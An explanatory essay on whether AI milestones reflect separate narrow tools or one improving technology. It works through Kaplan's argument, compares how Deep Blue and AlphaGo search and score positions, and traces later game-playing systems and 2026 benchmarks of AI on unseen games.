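# What headline AI achievements say about general progress: separate narrow tools or one improving technology

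## The claim and the terms it uses

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess program from IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Kaplan (2017), in *AI’s PR Problem*, pointed out that AlphaGo was not a refined version of Deep Blue. He rejected the natural reading of the two wins, that a single technology called artificial intelligence (AI) became good enough for chess and then for a harder game. His other example was that, in an ordinary car, the feature that beeps when the driver strays out of the lane works quite differently from the feature that plans the route.

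Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and co-founded Teknowledge, an early seller of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), according to Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He now teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford. In a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, he tried to calm fears about AI. Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned about its dangers, and a committee of the European Parliament wanted intelligent robots to be registered. Kaplan thought that a steady stream of stories about machines beating people had misled the public into believing that the machines were getting smarter.

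The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that machines are not on a path to sentience or to ambitions of their own. The second is that the celebrated achievements do not add up to one improving technology. Either could be true without the other. Electric motors, for example, improved enormously over a century without developing desires. Only the second claim affects how to interpret news of a new AI success.

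### The argument in steps

Kaplan does not number his steps, but the reasoning runs like this:

1. Famous AI results come from different techniques.
2. So a later success is not an improved version of an earlier one.
3. So a run of successes does not show one thing growing more capable.

He says that the achievements reported in the media are "for the most part" not evidence of great improvement in the field, and that engineers "often" cobble them together from unrelated tools. Because of these qualifiers, a single counterexample would not refute his claim. The important questions are how many of the headline results fit his description and whether that share has changed since 2017.

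Kaplan's last step does not follow from the one before it, because two programs can have no common ancestor and still improve for the same reason. Racing bicycles were not developed from aeroplanes, yet both get lighter when carbon fibre gets cheaper. To reach his conclusion, Kaplan also has to assume that the techniques share no common source of improvement, and he does not state this assumption.

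Kaplan's remarks elsewhere count against his claim that the tools are disparate. In Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an interview from a few months before the essay, he explained why programs that find patterns in data had come to dominate the field over the previous twenty years. He gave two causes, neither of which he considered a great scientific advance: computers had become about a million times more powerful, and huge amounts of data now existed in electronic form. Both causes help a great many tools at once. In *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, an opinion article for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he conceded that some of the newer tools work on tasks that look unrelated to a lay reader. High-speed trading, following objects in a video and predicting the spread of a disease all involve finding subtle patterns in a noisy stream of data, so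 similar tools serve for all three. Kaplan's explanation, that the tasks have more in common than they seem to, is reasonable, but it is a weaker position than saying the tools are disparate.

Still, separate programs can improve for the same reason and remain separate. If faster computers explain both a better translation program and a better chess program, then a run of successes shows that engineers across the field have better resources to work with, but not that any one program can do more than it could before.

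### One word for many things

Kaplan partly blames the name. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was a marketing term from the start, covering the diverse problems that the four wanted funding for, from programming languages to artificial neurons. Bender and Kaplan, who knew McCarthy, both say the name also set the group apart from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was already working on related questions under the name cybernetics. Kaplan suspects that nobody would be worried if McCarthy had chosen "logical programming" instead.

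The term "artificial intelligence" has continued to broaden. The linguist Emily Bender notes that it now covers, among other things, programs that calculate the shape of a protein, choose a move in chess, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of a face or produce text.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this in their book *AI Snake Oil* by imagining a language whose only word for any means of transport is "vehicle" (the passage appears in Spike, 2024, *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*). Its speakers argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and people call their vehicle dealers to ask when they can get one. Swindlers do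 well because buyers cannot tell which claims are plausible.

The mistake is to credit a whole group with something true of one member. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took up the comparison in a 2025 report on AI research, which Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes. He wrote that almost anything one says about "vehicles" will hold for only a small fraction of them. The rocket headline illustrates Kaplan's complaint because it reports a real advance but attaches it to the wrong noun.

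The vehicle story shows that a shared word is no evidence of a shared technology, but it does not rule one out. Real cars, trucks, boats and aeroplanes all used the internal combustion engine, and a better engine benefited all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that everything called AI is unrelated either, and write of "loosely related technologies". They contrast ChatGPT with the software that banks use to assess loan applicants, which works differently, serves other users and fails in other ways. But they group chatbots and image generators together as generative AI, whose progress they call genuine.

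### Techniques, systems and models

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing techniques with systems. A *technique* is a way of building a program. A *system* is a particular finished program, together with the hardware it runs on. One system may combine several techniques, as AlphaGo did.

The oldest division among techniques is between *hand-written rules* and *machine learning*. To filter junk email, a programmer can write a rule that discards any message containing "you have won". Or she can collect thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not junk and let a procedure extract the patterns that separate them, so that nobody writes the rule. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, used hand-written rules. Bender recounts that one of them turned the statement "You hate me" into the question "What makes you think I hate you?"

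According to Kaplan, rules worked well for proving theorems, solving puzzles and laying out circuits, while machine learning did far better at identifying objects in pictures and turning speech into text. The split goes back to the beginning of the field, when McCarthy favored mathematical logic and Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, tried to imitate how brain cells interact.

Today's *neural networks* descend from Rosenblatt's approach. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A phone camera that draws a box around each face in the picture typically uses one. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the output is right more often. Two networks with the same structure can do entirely different jobs if their weights differ.

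The procedure can adjust the weights using examples with known answers, like the marked emails, or through trial and error, which researchers call *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the program tries something and receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A child learns to ride a bicycle in roughly this way, by trying and falling, without worked examples.

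A *general-purpose model* is a single trained network that people use for many tasks without changing its weights. A familiar example is a chatbot that can both draft a cover letter and explain how to change a tyre. No such product was available to the public when Kaplan wrote his essay. By 2024, he said in Publishers Weekly's *Generative AI Will Save Us, Not Destroy Us* (2024) that the new systems were "much more general" than their predecessors.

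A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The written part of a driving test is a benchmark for people. A good score is evidence about how well someone drives but doesn't demonstrate it, and AI benchmarks have the same limitation.

### The case for one technology

The opposing view is that the tools increasingly come from a single technology, so advances on many tasks can have one cause. Its supporters had made this case about AlphaGo before Kaplan wrote. Hassabis (2016) announced the program as head of DeepMind in *AlphaGo*, and said its most significant feature was that it worked out how to win using general machine-learning techniques rather than hand-crafted rules. He hoped the same methods would one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease. This is compatible with Kaplan's example, because AlphaGo could be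 an early product of a technique that later succeeds elsewhere even if it did not descend from Deep Blue.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) state the claim most fully in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report from Stanford. They describe how AI developers came to share more of their methods and models over thirty years, a process they call homogenization. With the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, many applications could use the same learning procedure, though experts still had to hand-craft much of its input for language and images. From about 2010, many applications could also use the same network design. By the end of the 2010s, they had begun to share the trained model itself, with developers adapting a network that someone else had trained on a broad mass of data. Almost all the leading language systems of 2021 were adapted from a handful of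 such models. Any improvement to one of those models could immediately benefit everything built on it, but any defect could also spread to those systems, which the Stanford group regarded as a serious danger.

That is a direct answer to Kaplan's unstated premise. It names a common source of improvement and says how the improvement travels.

Karpathy (2021) wrote in *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible* that when he started out about a decade earlier, vision, speech and language were so separate that people in one area could not read papers from another. By 2021, he wrote, the networks in all of them looked almost identical. Most were versions of the transformer, a 2017 design in which every piece of the input connects to every other piece. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) compares the transformer to a hammer that, with a few tweaks,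 also turns out to be an excellent saw.

The best evidence in that article is a transfer from text to pictures. Engineers had designed the transformer for language, and researchers considered a different kind of network indispensable for image recognition. A team at Google Brain cut each picture into small squares, fed them into a transformer much as one feeds in words, and changed little else. The result classified images with over 90% accuracy and soon reached the top of the field on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. If language and image tools were entirely separate, the transformer should have needed far more rebuilding. However, Atlas Wang, a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, noted that many of the new vision models kept the best parts of the older design, and he expected hybrids to last.

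Bender wrote in 2026 that the systems grouped under the name AI are separate, and that "even if some of them use similar components, they are all purpose-built." This is plainly right for a protein program and a face matcher, because they have different weights and training one does nothing for the other. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot that translates, writes software and answers legal questions with the same weights. Kaplan would probably not defend it, since he described current AI systems as "very general tools" in a recent conversation with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*.

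Whether these tools share a technology depends on what they are supposed to have in common. Nearly all AI systems rely on computing power and data, and many use the same network design. Tasks share a set of trained weights only when people give them to the same model, and only in that case does a better model mean that the same system can now do more.

### Measuring progress without a theory

Kaplan also argued that AI has no coherent theory, a complaint that does not depend on how many techniques there are. He doubted that either of the two major approaches could supply one, because each has different strengths. Without a theory, he argued, people cannot gauge progress or reliably describe an advance, so the descriptions come from whoever is loudest.

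If Kaplan is right that nobody can gauge progress in the field, he has little basis for claiming, a paragraph earlier, that the tools are not growing ever smarter. His complaint is a reason to doubt confident claims in both directions.

Engineers compared steam engines by the work they got from a bushel of coal well before anyone had a sound theory of heat. Benchmarks similarly let AI researchers say that one system beats another on a stated set of tasks without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Inferring a general ability from the score is harder to justify. Bender objects that claims about what these systems can do are extrapolations from "specific, finite evaluation sets", and that they lack support unless someone can explain how the system produces its answers. A steam engine that lifts more water per bushel of coal at one mine will very likely do so at the next, but researchers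 have to check case by case whether a program that scores better on one set of problems will also do better on another.

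## How the chess and Go champions worked

The engineers behind both programs published their designs, so readers can check Kaplan's claim that AlphaGo was not a refined Deep Blue. Most programs that play board games well look ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach by which side stands better. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this division into a search function and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both use the two functions, but they carry out each one differently.

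### Deep Blue

Deep Blue started from the position on the board and generated every legal move, then every legal reply to each, and so on, building a tree of possible games. No computer can follow that tree to the end of every game, so the program stopped after a certain number of moves and scored the positions it had reached. It then worked back up the tree, assuming that both players always choose their best option. Under this rule, known as *minimax*, a move that sets a trap earns no credit if the opponent has a reply that avoids the trap.

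*Alpha-beta pruning* skips parts of the tree without changing the answer. Suppose the program has finished examining one move and found that it keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It turns to another move and finds that the first reply it examines wins its queen. The program can drop that move at once. Other replies may be even worse for the program, but this one already makes the move inferior to the first. The program skips the most when it tries the best moves first.

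Deep Blue also followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks and captures, further than quiet ones, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading.

The score came from chess knowledge that people had written down. By convention a pawn is worth one point, a rook five and a queen nine, so adding up each side's pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Deep Blue's designers adjusted this count for thousands of other features, such as how exposed the king is or whether a rook has a clear column in front of it. They aimed to include every feature they could find in chess books, and added more to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. They set the points for each feature largely by hand.

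Deep Blue got most of its computing power from 480 custom-made chips, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). The chips were installed in a 30-node IBM supercomputer, 16 to a node. The supercomputer's ordinary processors handled the first part of each search and passed positions to the chips. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and controlling the alpha-beta search. The whole machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

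Deep Blue could often do without the search at the start and end of a game. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book, a store of good early moves that the program could look up. For positions with only a few pieces left, the program had endgame tables, which list the exact result with perfect play. Programmers compute these tables by working backwards from checkmate.

Deep Blue was a refinement of earlier chess machines. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, had already built a machine called Deep Thought. He recalls that one of his goals then was to take a chess machine of the same class as Belle, a well-known Bell Labs computer, make it about a thousand times faster, and see what happened.

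### Why the chess recipe failed at Go

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* article in which DeepMind described AlphaGo. If each position has *b* legal moves and the program looks *d* turns ahead, counting both players' turns, the tree of possible moves ends in *b* to the power *d* positions.

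Looking four turns ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess (35 × 35 × 35 × 35) and about 3.9 billion in Go (250 × 250 × 250 × 250). At Deep Blue's speed, this would take less than a hundredth of a second for chess and about 20 seconds for Go. Looking eight turns ahead would take about three hours for chess and about 2,400 years for Go.

Those figures leave out pruning, which greatly reduces the search in both games. If the program tries the best move first at every point in the tree, alpha-beta pruning has to score only about 2 × *b* to the power *d*/2 positions. Eight turns ahead, that is about 3 million for chess and 7.8 billion for Go. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about 39 seconds to search the Go tree, which would be acceptable for a Go move. Real programs do worse, because ordering the moves perfectly would require already knowing the best ones. Still,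 the best case suggests that the number of legal moves was only part of what made Go hard.

The other part of the problem was scoring positions. A game of Go lasts about 150 turns, so a program that looks eight turns ahead has to judge positions that are far from finished. In chess, counting the pieces is a good guide to who is ahead, but in Go all the stones are alike, and the two players usually have about the same number on the board. A position's value depends instead on how much of the board each player will end up surrounding and which groups of stones will survive. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a group lives, and this may not be settled until dozens of moves later. It is very hard to list features and assign points to each, because the value of almost any feature depends on the rest of the board.

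Silver and colleagues recount that researchers believed it was intractable to score Go positions well enough for this kind of search. Alpha-beta search had not been effective in Go.

In 2006 Go programmers found a way to choose moves without scoring unfinished positions directly. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins, since a finished game of Go is easy to score. As the results come in, it spends more playouts on the moves that are doing well and neglects the others. Plaat writes that generations of researchers, including him, had grown up with minimax and its rule that every move must be tried. The new method deliberately missed moves, and it worked much better in Go.

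DeepMind later ran a tournament that gives an idea of the gain from Monte Carlo tree search. Crazy Stone, the strongest existing program that used the method, earned an *Elo* rating of 1,929, while GnuGo, which used older search methods, earned 431. A lead of 230 Elo points corresponds to a 79% chance of winning. Even so, computer Go had been stuck at strong amateur level for years.

### AlphaGo's networks

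DeepMind built AlphaGo by adding neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The version described in Nature beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015, and a later version with a similar design beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. It has 13 layers and processes the 19 × 19 points of the board much as an image-recognition network processes pixels. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. On positions not used in training, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another research group.

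The team then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training took one day and about 1.3 million games. Afterwards the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

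The *value network* replaces the hand-written score. It takes a position and returns a number that estimates who will win. DeepMind's first attempt to train it on human games failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network memorized games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games used for training and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took only one position from each. With this data the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

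AlphaGo also kept the playouts of earlier Go programs. The policy network needed about three milliseconds to choose a move, which was too slow for playing thousands of games to the end. For the playouts, AlphaGo used a much cruder method that took two millionths of a second to pick each move from small local patterns. This method matched the human player's choice only 24.2% of the time.

### How the search chose what to explore

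AlphaGo's search consists of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play down the tree. At every position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is the position and *a* is a possible move.
- *Q(s, a)* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
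- *P(s, a)* is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- *N(s, a)* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *N(s)* is the total for all moves from that position.
- *c* is a constant that controls how much the search explores. DeepMind set it to 5.

The Q term favors moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

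Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position, and that 80 of them tried move A, with an average result of 0.10. If the policy network gave A a probability of 0.40, its bonus is 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 81, or about 0.25. Adding the average result gives A a total of 0.35. Move B has a probability of 0.05 and has had four visits, with an average result of 0.05. Its bonus is 5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.50, and its total is 0.55. So the next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far. If B's average is unchanged after four more visits, its total drops to 0.33 and the search returns to A.

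When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position there with the formula

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here *v* is the value network's estimate, *z* is the result of one quick playout, and λ sets the balance between them. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gives them equal weight. AlphaGo then updates the averages and visit counts for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move with the most visits, since a few unusual results can distort an average.

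AlphaGo played better when its search used the original network, which imitated people, even though the copy that had improved through self-play was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The improved copy was still useful because its games supplied the training data for the value network.

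DeepMind also switched off parts of the program to measure what each contributed. The full program, running on one machine, had a rating of 2,890. The policy network without look-ahead was rated 1,517, and the search with playouts but neither network was rated 1,457. Both of these are well below Crazy Stone, while the full program is almost 1,000 points above it. AlphaGo's strength therefore depended on combining neural networks with search, which has the older history of the two.

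### Part by part

| Part | Deep Blue | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | Covers all moves except those that pruning rules out | Samples promising lines and may miss moves |
| Combining the results | Best option for each side at every turn | Average over many simulations |
| Scoring a position | Features and points that people chose | Value network and a quick playout |
| Source of the knowledge | Chess books, grandmasters and the designers | Human games, then self-play |
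| Opening moves | Prepared opening book | No opening book |
| Hardware | Custom chess chips with ordinary processors | Ordinary processors and graphics chips |

Both programs look ahead and score what they find, but they differ in every row of the table. Even the look-ahead differs, because alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search choose lines and combine results in different ways. In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo compensated by choosing positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely.

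The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thought DeepMind's contrast between hand-crafted rules and general-purpose learning was too neat. On the eve of the Lee Sedol match, he pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo used some hand-crafted features, and that people who knew a lot about Go had designed its networks and training schedule.

The Nature article supports his claim. Besides the positions of the stones, the networks' input included, for each point, how many stones a move there would capture, how many empty points would remain next to the player's own stones, and whether the move would succeed in a *ladder*, a long forced chase across the board that beginners learn to read. The quick playouts relied on patterns specific to Go, including some that the designers had written by hand. The value network had learned to judge games in which White receives 7.5 points for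 moving second, so DeepMind chose an unusual way of giving handicaps in its tournament to keep that number unchanged.

But the hand-made inputs mattered much less to AlphaGo than the hand-written score did to Deep Blue. AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of human moves with all its inputs, and 55.7% with only the raw board and the recent moves. Deep Blue could not have scored a position without its list of chess features. So DeepMind's contrast is exaggerated but basically sound.

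### A neural network in a chess engine

Chess programmers, meanwhile, kept improving Deep Blue's method. Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, used alpha-beta search and scored positions using chess concepts that experts had written by hand. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could do the scoring instead, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains, but they kept the same type of search.

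Neural networks had scored positions in games long before this. By 1994, a backgammon program that used one had reached master level, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But according to Plaat, researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for chess and Go.

Alpha-beta search has to score millions of positions a second. A network that takes a few milliseconds per position, as AlphaGo's policy network does, could score only a few hundred a second on one processor. Stockfish's network is small, and because a chess move changes very little on the board, the program usually recalculates only the affected parts of the network after each move. An ordinary processor can do this quickly. The design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

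The network was still slower than the old score. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined just over 50 million positions a second, about half as many as before. But it was stronger. In a test of 60,000 games against the version with the hand-written score, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. AlphaGo had also given up speed for better evaluation of each position, but to a much greater degree.

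*The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, a journal report on a computer chess tournament that began that month, called the addition of such a network "a radical change to the architecture" of Stockfish. That description fits how the program judges a position, but the rest of the program would have been familiar to the designers of Deep Blue.

Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, used it by default but still included the hand-written score. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written score. People still decide what information the network receives, and much of it is specific to chess. In Stockfish 18, for example, the developers added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Even with a better score, Stockfish still relies on fast search, and the same release can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

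Stockfish, the most successful program of Deep Blue's type, now also depends on training data from a program of AlphaGo's type. Its first networks learned from the evaluations of millions of positions, each based on a moderately deep search. Later ones learned from the open data of Leela Chess Zero, another free chess program, which follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Stockfish's developers called this data essential in their notes for version 17.

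### How far "not a refined version" holds

Kaplan's claim is true of Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The two programs used different search methods, scored positions differently and ran on different hardware, and neither could play the other's game. AlphaGo is better described as an improvement on Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program.

The claim is much less helpful as a guide to the techniques. Kaplan offered the two programs as an example of tools with little to do with each other, and in March 2017 they seemed to fit that description. Three and a half years later, a neural network made Deep Blue's kind of program considerably stronger without a change to the search. Neural networks that learned to score positions had then strengthened both Go and chess programs, so the techniques had at least one common source of improvement, contrary to Kaplan's unstated assumption.

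Stockfish also shows the limits of that objection. Its developers had to build a network small enough for its search, train it on chess positions and choose inputs that suited chess. A better Go program did not improve chess programs until people did that work, and Stockfish still could not play Go afterward.

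## General methods and general systems

Stockfish fits a pattern that Brundage described in his 2016 essay on AlphaGo. He wrote that results like DeepMind's mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems" rather than general approaches for building general systems. A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks, while a general system performs many different tasks, including some that nobody prepared it for.

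Brundage added that progress on general methods for narrow systems does not necessarily mean substantial progress toward general systems. Similarly, a flight school and a medical school can both teach with lectures, simulators and exams, but a pilot trained with these general methods still can't perform surgery.

Engineers who apply a general method to a new task usually start over. They choose the program's inputs and what counts as success, then train a new network from scratch for as long as it needs. A general system has to do without most of this help. It must work out what a new task requires and learn it with little practice, without losing its old skills. It also needs *transfer*, which means getting better at one task through training on another. A method can succeed at a hundred tasks in turn without solving any of these problems, because each system it produces learns only one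 task.

Brundage singled out transfer as what was missing and wrote that general systems had yet to have their "Atari/AlphaGo moment". He also suggested that researchers rate the generality of a finished system separately from that of the method that produced it.

Confusing general methods with general systems makes very different programs look alike. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) remarks that nobody would call Deep Blue or AlphaGo generally intelligent, since they "cannot even play Checkers (without re-training)". This is true of both systems, but retraining would not have helped Deep Blue, whose chips had chess built into their circuits. AlphaGo's networks could in principle have learned another board game, though in 2016 nobody knew how much of the design would have to change.

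### AlphaZero and MuZero

Brundage said that comparable play from self-play alone would raise his opinion of AlphaGo's methods, and so would superhuman play in other games with the same kinds of networks. DeepMind achieved both within two years.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned Go without human games. It started with the rules and made its first moves at random, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). It later won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

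The training is a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, using its network and a tree search to choose each move.
2. It records which moves the search preferred in each position and who won the game.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network's first guess comes closer to the search's choice, and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are then better too.

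The early games are nonsense, but even a nonsensical game of Go has a winner, and that gives the procedure something to learn from.

AlphaZero followed two months later. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it learned to beat the best specialised programs at chess and shogi and to outperform AlphaGo Zero at Go. This is an awkward case for Kaplan's argument, because a newspaper could have reported these victories as three separate achievements even though one technique produced them all.

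DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the one that plays chess can't play Go. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred game projects, puts AlphaZero in a category it calls per-game training, in which engineers reuse the algorithm and its settings but start training again for each game.

Besides the training time, people had to supply the game's rules, which the search uses to work out exactly what position each move leads to. They also had to supply an unambiguous score, as with AlphaGo. Plaat points out that people designed the network's input and output layers by hand for each game, so that it could take in a board position and output a move.

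Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". No perfect simulator exists for a robot screwing on a bottle cap, because physics simulators miss the details of how surfaces touch.

MuZero, the next program in the series, looked ahead without using the rules of the game. Instead, it learned a model that predicts how promising a line of play is and which moves are likely to be good. These predictions are enough to choose a move, so the model doesn't have to predict what the board will look like. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, a history of DeepMind's work on games, write that MuZero learned to play "without even knowing the rules".

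MuZero looked ahead without being given the game's rules, but it practised in real games, where other software enforced those rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and reported the result. A person could learn chess in much the same way, from a computer opponent that refuses illegal moves and announces checkmate. MuZero also needed separate training for each game.

Later work took this kind of generality much further. Luo and colleagues cite DreamerV3, a method that handled more than 150 tasks with the same training settings, though it still learned a separate model and way of acting for each task. Moufarek and Bolton claim that DeepMind's earlier work showed AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". The evidence doesn't extend to every game, and "enough training" includes training from scratch for each one.

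An older line of research, *general game playing*, aimed for a general system from the start. A single program receives the rules of a game in a formal language and has to play it. By 1992, a program called Metagamer could do this for games resembling chess. Plaat considers AlphaZero less general than general game-playing programs because they derive their inputs and outputs from the rules without human help.

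*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calls playing arbitrary unseen games from their rules alone "an enduring challenge". In its approach, a language model writes one search procedure for many games and works out hints about good moves from each game's rules.

### What DeepMind reused after AlphaGo

Moufarek and Bolton present DeepMind's history as a single line of progress in which each milestone produced "more capable and general systems". It runs from Atari games through AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and SIMA 2, which plays three-dimensional video games. What carried over from earlier work differed between these programs.

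AlphaZero and MuZero used AlphaGo's combination of neural networks, tree search and self-play but did not start from its weights. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for olympiad mathematics, applied AlphaZero's training method to formal proofs, and it too was a newly trained system.

AlphaFold is less closely related to AlphaGo. In 2018 Quanta Magazine speculated that a program might treat protein folding as a game and learn by trying to beat its own best score. DeepMind instead succeeded by training a network mainly on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. AlphaFold has no opponent and does not use AlphaGo's tree search. Moufarek and Bolton write that it "applied these foundations", which is fair if the foundations are neural networks and DeepMind's experience in training them, but AlphaFold is not a Go program adapted to biology.

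SIMA 2 reuses trained weights from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, rather than from AlphaGo. It works from the same screen image a player would see, follows instructions in ordinary language, and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its predecessors include Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network that used one set of weights for Atari games, robot control and language.

Sharing weights does not guarantee much transfer, however. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the amount of gameplay data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model in 120 combinations. More variety helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones. They conclude that skill with the interface seems to carry over more widely than knowledge of a particular world. Similarly, someone who has played many games with a mouse knows how to look around and pick things up in a new one, but not what the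 objects are for.

### Games that the system has never seen

A new game is a good test of a general system because the system's builders can't prepare for it. In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues argued that AI still does badly on this test. The paper, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, describes the result as "almost certain failure" when a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, plays a game it hasn't seen.

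NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the reasons. Programs trained by reinforcement learning become experts at exactly what they practised, and changing the colours or positions on the screen can defeat them. Programs that plan by search are more adaptable, but they need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have learned from text, not from long records of play. When one finishes a well-known game, engineers have often built it special tools for reading the screen, storing notes and carrying out moves.

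The group proposed as a standard that a system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them and no more playing time than a person would need. They called this a challenge "that we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". Popular Science reports that one reinforcement-learning program may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

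Experiments with language models had suggested the same conclusion. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) tested models on newly generated games against programs trained on each game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won between 7.5% and 9% of their games. Models that work through a problem at length before answering, such as o1, won between 31% and 36%.

#### AI GameStore

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test that Togelius proposed. They started with 7,500 games from the App Store and Steam and filtered them for popularity, good reviews and suitability. A language model then wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, and human players played these and asked for corrections. The team keeps 90 of the games private so that AI developers can't train models on them.

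The 106 human participants each played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games, also for two minutes of game time each. The game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next actions. Even with these pauses, the best model scored only 8.5% of the typical human score.

This figure is a *geometric mean*, which very low scores pull down sharply. If a model scores 25% of the human level on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest, its ordinary average is 17%, but its geometric mean is about 8.5%. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the models making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and scoring 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves.

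The 8.5% is limited evidence for two reasons. Two minutes is enough to test a first encounter but not to show how well a model would play after several hours. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were also well behind the best ones available by the autumn of 2026.

#### DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with much less one-sided results. It uses 70 handwritten games whose rules and goals are hidden from the player. Everything appears as short strings of text, so a model can't fail by misreading a picture. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, which the player has to discover by experimenting. Many of the games include a sandbox where the player can try things out without using up the allotted moves.

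Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, won 50 of the 70 games. The weakest model won one. At least one person beat every game on a first attempt, but a typical person might not win all 70, because the team recruited from academia and puzzle-solving communities and some plays lasted more than an hour.

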